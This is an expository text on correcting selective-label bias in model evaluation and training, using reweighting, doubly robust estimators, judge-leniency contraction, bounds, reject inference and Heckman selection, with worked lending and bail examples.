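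Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n can reduce the noise. Statisticians call the result a self-normalised or Hájek estimate. Suppose that, by chance, the lender accepts 110 people from band B instead of 100, and 66 of them repay. The original formula gives 450 + 330 = 780 repayers out of 1,000, or 78%. The self-normalised version divides by 500 + 550 = 1,050 and gives 74.3%. Across repeated samples of new applicants, the original estimate would have a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, and the self-normalised one about 2.7. Self-normalising introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

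Clipping replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 3, each band B borrower counts three times instead of five. The effective sample size rises from 327 to 440, but the self-normalised estimate moves from 75% to 630/800, or about 79%. This shift is a bias that does not shrink with more data if the limit stays at 3. The clipped estimate is also exactly the repayment rate under the proposed rule that accepts all of band A and 60% of band B, so clipping in effect changes the population that the estimate describes.

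An analyst can make such a change openly. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* cites work by Matsouaka and Zhou recommending "overlap weights" over trimming when some acceptance probabilities are close to 0 or 1. These weights are largest for people who had a reasonable chance of either decision, and the analyst reports a result for that group only.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

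Another approach is to model the outcome instead of the decision. The lender fits a model m(x) that predicts repayment from the accepted cases, applies it to every applicant, and averages the predictions:

(1/n) × Σ m(Xᵢ).

In the example, m is 0.9 for band A and 0.6 for band B, so the estimate is (450 + 300)/1,000 = 75%. When the goal is to score another model, m predicts that model's error on each case instead of repayment.

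This outcome-model estimator does not use acceptance probabilities and is usually less noisy than weighting. It requires m to be accurate for all kinds of applicants, including those the lender rarely accepted, and it still requires that no relevant information went unrecorded. It can also hide a lack of overlap. If the lender never accepted anyone from band B, a model fitted to band A could still produce a prediction for band B, but no observed outcome would support it.

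### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses weighted outcomes to correct them:

(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Oᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ) ].

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that 80% of band B would repay. Its predictions then add up to 850 repayers. But only 60 of the 100 band B borrowers repaid, 20 fewer than predicted. Dividing this shortfall by 0.2 gives 100, and subtracting that from 850 gives the correct total of 750.

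The estimator also works if the outcome model is right and the acceptance probabilities are wrong, because the prediction errors then average to zero even with the wrong weights. The table shows the results when the lender gets one or both wrong for band B.

| Mistake about band B | Weighting | Outcome model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Predicts 80% repayment instead of 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
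| Uses an acceptance probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 60% | 85% | 80% |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove that the bias is the average of Δ(X) × δ(X), where Δ is the outcome model's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true acceptance probability to the one used. In the last row, Δ is 0.2 and δ is 0.5 for band B, so their product is 0.1. Band B is half of the applicants, so the overall error is 5 percentage points.

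The product is small when both errors are small, but δ can be large if the lender underestimates a probability. If the lender used a probability of 0.05 for band B and predicted 80% repayment, the doubly robust estimate would be 45%, much worse than the outcome model's 85%. Weighting alone would give 165%, which is impossible.

The method provides less protection than its name can suggest. In the example of the loan officer's interviews, the outcome model estimates from the records that 80% of band B repay. The observed borrowers match that prediction, so the method makes no correction, and the estimate is 85%. All three methods give the same wrong answer because they assume that the accepted members of a band represent the rest.

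Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea to combine a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a large unlabelled one. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) shows that this method belongs to the same family of estimators and extends it to true and false positive rates and AUROC. *Imputation is all you need* (2026) finds that some flexible outcome models weight the data implicitly, so their bias is also a product of two errors.

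### How the estimators perform

Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. They hid most of the outcomes at random, so they knew the probabilities exactly. The doubly robust estimator had the lowest typical error on seven datasets, tied with weighting on one and was slightly worse on another. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 examples, the typical errors were 0.213 for the outcome model, 0.049 for weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator.

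Two more recent comparisons under selective labels reach different conclusions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used records from US intensive care units to study how a model trained at one hospital would perform at others. The patients were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and which of them were observed, so they could calculate the true error. Their doubly robust estimator, which corrects for both selective labels and differences between the hospitals' patients, had the least bias at the three hospitals with unusual patient populations. Weighting alone for both problems was noticeably biased there. In simpler simulations both methods were approximately unbiased, but the doubly robust one was less noisy.

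The simulations met the main condition by design, since labelling depended only on recorded features. When Ulichney and Coston added an unrecorded variable that affected both labelling and outcomes, every estimator became more biased as the variable's influence grew.

The second comparison, in *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), used real loans from the online lender Monedo. The data included a group of applicants accepted without any scoring, so their repayments show how well a model performs on the whole population. The table, from the 2024 preprint, gives the typical gap between each method's estimate and that performance.

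| Measure estimated | Ignoring refused applicants | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.123 | 0.128 | not calculated |
| Brier score (average squared error of the probabilities) | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| Default rate among applicants the model would accept | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.117 |

Weighting barely helped, and the doubly robust estimator was the worst method on both measures for which Kozodoi and colleagues used it. They attribute its poor performance to the difficulty of predicting errors from many features and to the adjustments needed to apply the method to lending. A method that fills in outcomes for refused applicants did much better, with an AUROC error of 0.011.

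Poor overlap may also have contributed. Monedo had automated its approvals and accepted only 20–40% of applicants. If a score cut-off made most of those decisions, many refused applicants had almost no chance of acceptance, and no reweighting of the accepted borrowers could represent them. This was less of a problem in the hospital simulations. Together, the studies suggest that the doubly robust estimator is a good default when its conditions hold, but is unlikely to help a lender with a hard cut-off.

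### Weights for evaluation and weights for training

Leaving out unlabelled cases generally biases a performance measure unless the labels are missing completely at random (*Model Evaluation in the Dark*, 2025), so evaluation nearly always needs a correction.

Training often does not. A weighted training procedure minimises

Σ Oᵢ × loss(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ) / π(Xᵢ),

where f is the model. But if acceptance depends only on features that the model uses, the repayment rate for a given X is the same among accepted applicants as among all applicants. A model flexible enough to represent that rate at every X will learn it from the accepted cases with or without weights, given enough data. Weights then mostly add noise. This applies only where the lender has accepted people, since neither version has data elsewhere.

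Weights matter when the model is too simple. A model that must predict the same probability for everyone will learn 84.5% without weights and 75% with them. A model that can use the band will learn 90% and 60% either way. Most models fall between these extremes, and the weights affect which applicants they fit best.

Weights can also help when the decision depended on a recorded feature that the model does not use. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse applicants because of a county court judgment that is not among the model's inputs. They also mention features that an earlier model used but that privacy rules now prohibit. If the lender still has these features for past applicants, it can use them to calculate the acceptance probabilities.

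In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, selective testing reversed a model's ranking of patients. Weights based only on the model's input, the ECG, did not prevent the reversal, because they changed how much each kind of ECG counted but not which patients with that ECG had been tested. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on clinical signs the model could not see, restored a ranking better than chance.

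On the Monedo data, weighting during training raised AUROC only from 0.798 to 0.804. The default rate among applicants the model would accept fell from 23.9% to 23.5%, but the Brier score worsened slightly.

### What to log

An organization can calculate these corrections later only if it records the necessary information when it makes each decision. Pinterest uses a model to decide which posts need human review, and audits a sample of those the model lets through. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records whether each label came from routine review or an audit, and the probability of the audit. If Pinterest audits 1% of a group of posts, each violation it finds there counts 100 times in the estimated miss rate.

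A log for a lender or hospital would need to contain the following.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every case, including refusals, with its features as they were at the time | The estimates average over all cases, and later updates may reflect the decision itself |
| The probability of the final decision | It determines the weight, and may be impossible to reconstruct later |
| The model version, score, cut-off and date | The decision rule may change over time |
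| Any human override and the reason for it | A recorded reason can become part of X |
| Whether an outcome arrived, when, and how | Routine results and audits have different probabilities |

The log must record the probability of the final decision because a model's recommendation may not determine what happens. In the advertising systems that Malmir and colleagues study, after the ranking model selects an advertisement, auctions, audience targeting and business rules can all change which one a person sees. The logs do not record these steps, so the team cannot calculate the probabilities of the final decisions and relies mainly on an outcome model.

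A lender with a hard cut-off could correctly log acceptance probabilities of 1 above it and 0 below it, but there would still be no overlap. The lender would need to accept some applicants below the cut-off at random to learn about them.

### Checks before trusting a corrected figure

The weights on the accepted cases should add up to roughly the total number of cases. In the example they add up to 1,000, but if the lender used 0.4 for band B they would add up to only 750. The same check works for any recorded feature. For example, after weighting, the borrowers' average income should be close to the average for all applicants. A large gap means the probabilities are wrong or some group is missing.

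The analyst should then look for groups with few or no accepted cases and report their share of the population. The analyst should also report the effective sample size and the largest weight next to the corrected figure. Both should be calculated separately for any subgroup that matters, because the overall values can seem adequate even when a key estimate depends on very few people. In Bhasin and colleagues' example, the effective sample size is 60 out of 100, yet the estimate of missed cases depends on three charts.

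It also helps to calculate the result with and without clipping, with each of the three estimators, and with no correction at all. Gao and colleagues report unweighted figures as a secondary check. If the result changes a lot with the clipping limit, a few cases largely determine it. Analysts who estimate the probabilities or outcomes with flexible models should fit those models on one part of the data, calculate the corrected figure on another, and then swap the parts. This procedure, called cross-fitting, prevents a model from being judged on cases it has memorised.

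A result can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In the loan officer example, the weights add up to 1,000, the effective sample size is 327 and all three estimators agree on 85%. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example from a test of whether language models' written reasoning is faithful. The researchers took an estimate based only on questions that a model had answered correctly, and used weights to correct for that selection. The maximum weight was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472, neither of which suggested a problem. But the researchers also had results for all the questions, which gave a true rate of 50.7%. The weighted estimate was 56.4%, and weighting had removed only 23% of the original error.

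## Using differences between decision-makers

Reweighting cannot correct for a loan officer's unrecorded impressions of an applicant, and bail judges also act on information that isn't in the file. A court could observe some of the missing outcomes by releasing some defendants at random, but few courts would free someone they consider dangerous to get better data. D'Amour points out that high stakes make careful evaluation harder as well as essential.

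Many courts assign judges to cases almost at random, and judges differ widely in severity. Leslie, an economist, cites a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received their cases at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Judge-leniency designs use such differences, because a lenient judge's records include outcomes that would not have been observed under a strict judge.

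### What a lenient judge's records add

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. Judge L is lenient and releases 900, of whom 180 fail (they miss a court date or commit another offence). Judge S is strict and releases 700, of whom 120 fail.

Judge S's records don't show how the 300 detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the two caseloads differ only by chance, so Judge L also received about 300 people whom Judge S would have detained. Judge L detained only 100 people in total, so at least 200 of those 300 must have been released. Their outcomes are in the data, although nobody can tell which of the released defendants they are.

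Judge L released 200 more people than Judge S and had 60 more failures. Dividing 60 by 200 gives a 30% failure rate for the extra people, provided that Judge L would release everyone whom Judge S would release. Economists call this condition monotonicity. If the judges disagree about who is risky, Judge L might detain 50 people whom Judge S would release, and release 250 whom Judge S would detain. The 60 extra failures would then be the failures among the 250 minus those among the 50, and dividing by 200 would not generally give the failure rate of either group.

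### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* compares a model with a strict judge using a method called contraction, which doesn't require working out what that judge would have done with any particular person. The method starts with the people a lenient judge released, then uses the model's scores to choose whom to remove from that group until the release rate matches the strict judge's.

The inputs are a risk score for every case and a target release rate r.

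1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Let N be the number of cases this judge decided and R the number of people released.
2. Rank the R released defendants from the highest predicted risk to the lowest.
3. Remove people from the top of the list, as if the model had detained them, until only rN remain. The number to remove is (1 − r)N − (N − R), which is the total number of detentions required minus those the judge already made.
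4. Count the failures among the people who remain, and divide by N.
5. Compare the result with the failure rate of a judge who releases a share r of a comparable caseload.

In the example, N is 1,000, R is 900 and r is 0.7, so the number to remove is 300 − 100 = 200. Suppose 90 of the 200 people with the highest scores failed. Removing these 200 people leaves 700 releases and 180 − 90 = 90 failures.

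| | Judge L | Judge L, then the model | Judge S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Failures | 180 | 90 | 120 |
| Failures as a share of all cases | 18% | 9% | 12% |
| Failures as a share of releases | 20% | 12.9% | 17.1% |

Contraction defines the failure rate as failures divided by all cases, including detained defendants, so the comparison is between 9% and 12%. The denominator doesn't affect the ranking when release rates are equal, but it matters a great deal when they differ. If a judge released only 100 of 1,000 people and 30 of them failed, the judge's failure rate would be 3%, even though 30% of those released failed.

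At the same release rate, then, the model produces a quarter fewer failures than Judge S because its 200 extra detentions include more people who would have failed. These people make up 45% of the model's extra detainees, compared with 30% of Judge S's if the two judges rank people alike.

The 9% applies to a procedure in which Judge L decides first and the model then detains 200 more people. If the model replaced the judges entirely, the decisions could differ, because it might release some of the 100 people whom Judge L detained. The court can count these people because the model can score everyone, including those with no observed outcome. Suppose the model would release the 700 people with the lowest scores out of all 1,000, and 20 of them are among Judge L's detainees. At worst, all 20 would fail, and none of the 20 people detained in their place would have failed if released. Failures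 would then rise from 90 to 110, which is still fewer than under Judge S. If there were 40 such people, the worst case would be 130 failures, so the model could do better or worse than Judge S.

### What has to be true

The judges must receive comparable cases. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) describes why this is plausible in New York City. Supervising judges rotate bail judges through day and night shifts in each county courthouse, and most defendants appear soon after arrest, so police and lawyers can rarely predict who will hear a case. But judges can request particular days or shifts, and people arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning. So comparisons are fair only between judges working in the same court at similar times.

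An analyst can partly check this by testing whether lenient and strict judges received defendants with similar records. Arnold and colleagues found no statistically significant overall imbalance, with p-values of 0.300 for white defendants and 0.101 for Black defendants, though they acknowledge that some versions of the test passed only narrowly. The test also cannot check unrecorded features, which are the reason for using the method.

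The judge must also affect the defendant's behaviour only through the decision to release or detain, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. If lenient judges sent text reminders of court dates to everyone they released, the reminders would lower their failure rates, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to a model scored on their cases. Arnold and colleagues say that nobody can fully test this condition, but they consider it reasonable for bail in New York, where the judge makes a single decision and the outcome follows fairly soon. Only 14.4% of defendants there got out after a judge set money bail, and most of the others who were released faced no conditions.

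Contraction does not require monotonicity. The 9% and the 12% are failure rates for two ways of handling similar caseloads, and both remain valid if the judges disagree about who is dangerous. An analyst does need monotonicity to say how the particular people a strict judge detained would have behaved.

The most lenient judge must also have heard many cases. With 1,000 cases each, the model's 3-point advantage over Judge S has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.7 points. With 250 cases each, the interval would run from −2.4 to 8.4, and the court could not tell whether the model was better or worse. Choosing the judge with the highest release rate can select someone who has heard only 20 cases and happened to release all 20. Setting a minimum caseload or pooling several lenient judges helps. The cases should also be absent from the model's training data.

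Finally, the approach requires decision-makers who differ from one another. Those at lenders, hospitals and immigration authorities may do so, and Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, cite work extending contraction to immigration detention. But a bank that applies one automated cut-off to every application has no lenient officer whose records it could examine.

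### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind. It covers about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, using information available at the bail hearing, and tested it on other cases. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, the risk New York law required judges to consider. The paper often calls failure to appear "crime", so its headline figures are easy to misread.

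The team sorted judges into five groups by leniency and applied contraction to the releases of the most lenient group. Stricter judges had fewer failures, as expected, but the model reduced failures more with the same number of extra detentions. The stricter judges had jailed some people whom the model rated as fairly safe, instead of always detaining the riskiest defendants first.

The best-known results come from a policy simulation in which the model replaces the judges' decisions. In the simulation, crime falls by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate falls by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

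These figures need stronger assumptions than contraction does. Contraction only adds detentions to those of a lenient judge, whereas the simulation also releases people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved, and then examine how far unrecorded differences could change the result. New York judges released about 73% of defendants in this period, so cutting detention by 41.9% would raise the release rate to roughly 84%. Some judges already released defendants at that rate, but not necessarily the same people. The evidence that the model can choose additional detainees better than strict judges is therefore stronger than the estimate of how many people a court could safely release.

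A judge might also have a different goal. Someone who cares mostly about violence could reasonably release a person who is likely to miss a hearing and jail one who is likely to turn up. This judge would look like a poor predictor if we counted only missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. These findings make it less likely that different goals explain the whole result, though they cannot cover every goal a judge may have.

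In later work, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This supports the claim that judges make mistakes, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gains or show how much harm the errors cause, which a court would still need to know.

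### Extrapolating beyond the most lenient judge

Judge L's records don't include what would have happened if the 100 people Judge L detained had been released. Those people stay detained under contraction, so the method doesn't require their outcomes. But some questions depend on those outcomes, such as how many of all 1,000 defendants would fail if the court released everyone.

Arnold and colleagues imagine a judge who releases nearly everybody. With random assignment, the failure rate among the defendants this judge releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists in New York, so they plot each real judge's release rate against the failure rate among the defendants released by that judge, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

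In the example, Judge S releases 70% of defendants and 17.1% of those released fail, while Judge L releases 90% and 20% fail. The failure rate rises by about 1.4 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives a failure rate of 21.4%. That implies 214 failures among Judge L's 1,000 defendants, including 34 among the 100 detainees.

With the same estimate, an analyst can calculate the share of people with good outcomes whom the decision-maker accepts, a fairness measure that the lender in the running example could not calculate. If 786 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well, Judge L releases 720 of them, or 92%, and Judge S releases 580, or 74%. The analyst can calculate these shares separately for each racial group and compare them.

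Arnold and colleagues used differences among 268 judges to estimate how many defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. Their straight-line estimates were 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. After adjustment for court and time, the judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants. By the paper's most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap, or 62%, remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and differences in average risk accounted for the rest.

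The method does not require monotonicity, but it depends on the shape of the line where there are no data. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a second study of the same court system, reports misconduct rates among released defendants of 27% for white people and 34% for Black people. Combined with the first study's figures, these rates imply that somewhat more than half of the detained defendants in each group would have committed misconduct if released. This may well be right, since judges are presumably trying to detain the riskiest people, but no judge's records can confirm it. In the first study, curved lines gave similar answers to the straight one. This is reassuring within the range of judges' actual release rates, but less so beyond it, where the line covers defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

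The second study uses the same technique to correct a prediction model. A linear regression can be calculated from a small set of averages over its training data, such as the average outcome and the average product of the outcome with each feature. The team calculated each average separately for each judge's released defendants, then extrapolated it to a release rate of 100%. They could then fit the regression as if the court had released everyone.

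The correction reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5%, from 0.24. However, the team calculated the error from the same extrapolated averages it used to fit the corrected model. Because the regression minimised this error, an improvement was certain, and its size is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

Correcting the model for selection barely changed the racial gap in its risk scores. The original model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. To remove the gap, the researchers had to adjust the model's inputs, such as prior convictions, which differed by race even among people with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model's error was still 12.1% lower than the original's.

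### When several judges determine a model's error

Contraction compares a model with particular judges. An analyst may instead want to know how often the model's predictions would be wrong across all defendants. Chen, Li and Mao work out when data from several decision-makers are enough to calculate this error rate exactly and when the data give only a range of possible values.

They treat the judge as an instrument. Besides the exclusion restriction, this requires that judges differ in how often they release people with the same recorded features, and that assignment has no connection with unrecorded information once those features are known. Write Z for the judge, D for release and F for failure, with F equal to 1 if the person would fail after release. For people with features X, the exact formula is

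P(F = 1 | X) = Cov(D × F, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges, this is the difference in failures per case divided by the difference in release rates. Once the analyst knows the failure probability for every kind of defendant, the model's error follows, because a prediction of "no failure" is wrong exactly as often as such people fail.

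Suppose all the defendants in the example look the same on paper. The formula gives (18% − 12%) / (90% − 70%) = 30%. This cannot be the failure rate for everyone, because Judge L saw 180 failures and detained 100 people. Even if all 100 would have failed, the total would be 280 in 1,000, or 28%. The 30% is the rate among people on whom the judges' decisions differ, who are riskier than the average defendant.

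Random assignment is therefore not enough. The formula is correct only under a further condition: the effect of the judge on a person's chance of release must be uncorrelated with that person's risk, among people with the same recorded features. Chen, Li and Mao prove that the formula holds if this is true and fails if it is not. They give three situations in which the condition is met:

- The data contain everything needed to predict the outcome.
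- Some unrecorded facts affect the decision and others affect the outcome, and the two sets of facts are independent.
- All judges react to unrecorded facts in the same way, so that each fact adds or subtracts the same number of percentage points whoever hears the case.

Another example shows how the last of these works. Half the defendants are calm in court and half are agitated, but the data do not record which. If released, 10% of the calm and 50% of the agitated would fail, so the true average is 30%. A lenient judge releases 95% of the calm and 75% of the agitated. A strict judge releases 75% and 55%, which is 20 points lower for both groups. Per 1,000 cases, the lenient judge has 850 releases and 235 failures, and the strict judge has 650 and 175. The lenient judge therefore has 200 more releases and 60 more failures, and dividing 60 by 200 gives the true average of 30%.

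Suppose instead that the strict judge responds more strongly to agitation, releasing 90% of calm defendants and 40% of agitated ones. The judge still releases 650 defendants, but only 145 fail, and the formula gives 90/200 = 45%. Real judges surely differ in how much weight they give to a defendant's manner, and Chen, Li and Mao accept that the condition is often implausible.

Without it, the judges' records give a range. Each judge's records give a lower limit on the failure rate, assuming that none of the detained people would have failed, and an upper limit, assuming that all of them would have. The true rate must lie within every judge's limits. In the original example, the limits are 18% to 28% for Judge L and 12% to 42% for Judge S, so the range is 18% to 28%. A model that predicts "no failure" for all these people is therefore wrong in between 18% and 28% of cases. Chen, Li and Mao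 prove that the range is as narrow as these assumptions permit.

Judge S's records don't narrow the range here, because Judge L's limits lie inside Judge S's. This always happens when the judges rank people alike. When they rank people differently, a judge less lenient than Judge L can narrow the range. If a third judge releases 850 of 1,000 people and 200 fail, the lower limit rises to 20%, since at least 200 people in every 1,000 would fail if released. The third judge must have released some people whom Judge L would have detained, revealing outcomes that Judge L's records could not contain.

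A range is also enough to train a classifier. With two possible outcomes, the classifier that minimises the worst-case error predicts failure for a kind of defendant if the midpoint of the range is above 50%. Chen, Li and Mao tested this approach and the exact formula on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment records. They invented ten loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers would have refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable that was related to repayment but withheld from the models.

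Inverse-probability weighting did about as well as no correction, as expected when unrecorded information drives decisions. The new methods did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden variable became more important. The method based on ranges beat the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula divides by the difference between officers' acceptance rates and so becomes unstable when those rates are close. But the decisions were simulated, and the simulation assigned cases to officers at random. The experiment shows that the methods work when their main assumptions hold, but it does not test how often real courts and banks satisfy them.

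### When every judge agrees

All of these methods depend on disagreement between judges, because an outcome missing from one judge's records can be filled in only if another judge would have released the defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* criticises contraction for this reason. If every judge detains the same kind of person, outcomes for those people are never observed, however many cases there are.

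Suppose 40 of Judge L's 100 detainees had threatened a witness, and no judge in the city would have released them. If the file does not mention the threats, a model may give these people low risk scores. Contraction never counts those scores as errors because it keeps these people in jail. A court that then let the model decide alone could release all 40 and would not expect the resulting failures. Because the judges all agree on these cases, contraction misses the model's worst mistakes where human knowledge may be most valuable.

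One reply is that the criticism does not affect the question contraction was designed to answer. If the model only chooses whom to detain in addition to those a lenient judge detains, people whom every judge would detain stay in jail either way, so their hidden outcomes do not affect the comparison. The court can ensure this in practice by letting the model recommend release only for people whom a lenient judge would also release, but this requires keeping a lenient judge involved.

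Extrapolation is a weaker solution. It estimates the average failure rate of people whom every judge would detain from people about whom judges disagreed. If the first group is different in kind, as defendants who threaten witnesses are, a line fitted to the second will predict their failure rate wrongly. Chen, Li and Mao's exact formula does not solve this problem, because it relies on the assumption that everyone has some chance of release, whatever their recorded and unrecorded features. Assuming first that none of the people whom every judge detains would fail, and then that all of them would, gives a range that includes the true value, but it may be too wide to be useful if judges agree about many people.

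If experienced judges who differ about most cases all refuse to release a particular kind of defendant, they may know something that isn't in the file, and an analyst could use their shared refusal as a substitute for the unobserved outcome. But the judges may also share a prejudice, and their records would look the same in either case.

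## Filling in or bounding outcomes that were never observed

When nobody ever accepts a certain kind of case, neither reweighting nor comparing decision-makers can supply the missing outcomes. An analyst can either add an assumption strong enough to give a figure for the missing group or report a range.

Suppose the lender accepts all 500 applicants in band A and none of the 500 in band B, and 450 of those accepted repay. Between 0 and 500 of the band B applicants would have repaid, so the overall repayment rate is between 45% and 95%. The range is 50 percentage points wide because half the outcomes are missing, and it would be just as wide with a million applicants if half the outcomes were still missing.

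If the lender assumes that between 40% and 80% of band B would repay, the total is between 650 and 850 repayers, and the range narrows to 65% to 85%. If it assumes exactly 60%, the answer is 75%. The records fit all three answers equally well, so the lender needs a reason from outside the records to accept either assumption.

### Reject inference

Lenders usually fill in the missing outcomes using reject inference, whose methods differ mainly in what they assume about refused applicants. The loan officer example shows how much these assumptions matter. In band A, 405 of 450 borrowers repaid, and in band B, 80 of 100 did, while the true repayment rate across all 1,000 applicants is 75%.

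| Method | Assumption about refused applicants | Estimated repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | None would repay | 48.5% |
| Extrapolation | They would repay as often as borrowers in the same band | 85% |
| Extrapolation with a hard cut-off | Everyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50% would repay | 93.5% |
| Parcelling, factor of 2 | They would default twice as often as borrowers in the same band | 76.5% |
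| Parcelling, factor of 3 | They would default three times as often | 68% |

Parcelling can account for the officer's unrecorded judgement only if the lender picks the right factor, which it cannot determine from its records.

Extrapolation adds no information about refused applicants, because their labels come from a model of the accepted ones. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, explain that refitting a model to such labels barely changes its coefficients if the same relationship holds for both groups. But refitting makes the standard errors too small, because it treats guessed labels as observed outcomes.

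Outside data can add information about unobserved outcomes. Crook and Banasik describe work by Ash and Meester, who used credit bureau records to see how refused applicants had repaid other lenders. For business leases, this brought the estimated share of bad cases much closer to the true share. However, this method provides no direct evidence about applicants whom every lender refused.

### Tests on applicants whom lenders would normally refuse

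Few lenders have accepted everyone, so there have been few good tests of reject inference. Crook and Banasik obtained records from a credit provider that accepted almost all its applicants during a period in 1997. The provider also supplied the decisions of its usual scoring model, which would have accepted about 8,200 of the 12,200 applicants. The researchers could therefore hide the outcomes of the other 4,000 during training and use them in testing.

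A model trained only on the applicants the provider would have accepted had an AUROC of 0.782 on a sample of all applicants. A model trained on everyone scored 0.784, so knowing every missing outcome would have added only 0.002. Reweighting lowered the score to 0.777. One likely reason the gap was so small is that the provider's rule used almost no information that the new models lacked.

Selection harmed evaluation much more. The model trained on accepted applicants classified 76.2% of cases correctly when tested only on accepted applicants, but 70.8% when tested on all applicants.

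Kozodoi and colleagues studied a harder case, the Monedo data, in which 39% of ordinary borrowers defaulted, compared with 66% of the 1,967 applicants whom the company had accepted at random. They trained models on the ordinary borrowers' records with different corrections and tested them on the random sample.

| Training method | AUROC | Default rate among applicants the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
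| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them using credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning, the team's own method, first discards the refused applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who most resemble the accepted ones, because they add little information. A few of the remaining applicants, those with the most extreme predictions, then receive labels from a simple model, with more labeled as defaulters than as repayers. A more flexible model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving. Discarding applicants at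 the start contributed the largest share of the gain.

The method works partly by leaving most refused applicants unlabelled. Kozodoi and colleagues found that filling in every refused applicant's outcome produced worse models than labelling a small, carefully chosen set. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) takes a similar approach, using outlier detection and prediction confidence to decide which refused applicants to label. This may improve a model's predictions for applicants near the edge of the accepted group, but it doesn't show how applicants far beyond that edge would behave.

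Filling in outcomes helped more with evaluation than with training. To estimate a model's performance, the team gave each refused applicant a random outcome, using the default probability from an existing score. They calculated the performance measure on accepted and refused applicants together, then averaged it over many draws. The typical error in the estimated default rate fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In a calculation with simulated loan terms, better evaluation raised profit by as much as 5.7 cents per dollar lent, and better training by as much as 2.1 cents.

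Monedo had automated its approvals, so these results may not carry over to a lender whose staff often overrule the score. Lenders also still disagree about whether reject inference is worth the effort. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate gains.

### The Heckman selection model

Heckman's model is meant to correct for the officer's unrecorded judgement without a guessed factor. It uses a variable that affects the chance of acceptance but has no other connection with repayment.

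Suppose two branches of a bank serve similar applicants, but one has less money to lend. That branch accepts 20% of applicants and earns an average of $170 per loan, while the other accepts 50% and earns $110. The stricter branch earns more per loan because its officers pick only the applicants who seem best, so the difference in earnings shows how much the officers' unrecorded judgement matters.

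In the model, the bank accepts an applicant if a(X, W) + U is above zero, and the profit on a loan is b(X) + V. W is the branch's budget, while U and V are unrecorded influences that follow a joint normal distribution. The average profit on accepted loans is then

b(X) + c × λ, where λ = φ(a) / Φ(a).

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area to its left, which equals the acceptance probability. c is larger when the unrecorded reasons for acceptance predict profit better. λ is 1.40 at an acceptance rate of 20%, 0.80 at 50% and 0 at 100%. The two branches differ by $60 in profit and 0.60 in λ, so c is $60 / 0.60 = $100. Subtracting 1.40 × $100 from $170 leaves $30, the estimated average profit if the bank accepted everyone.

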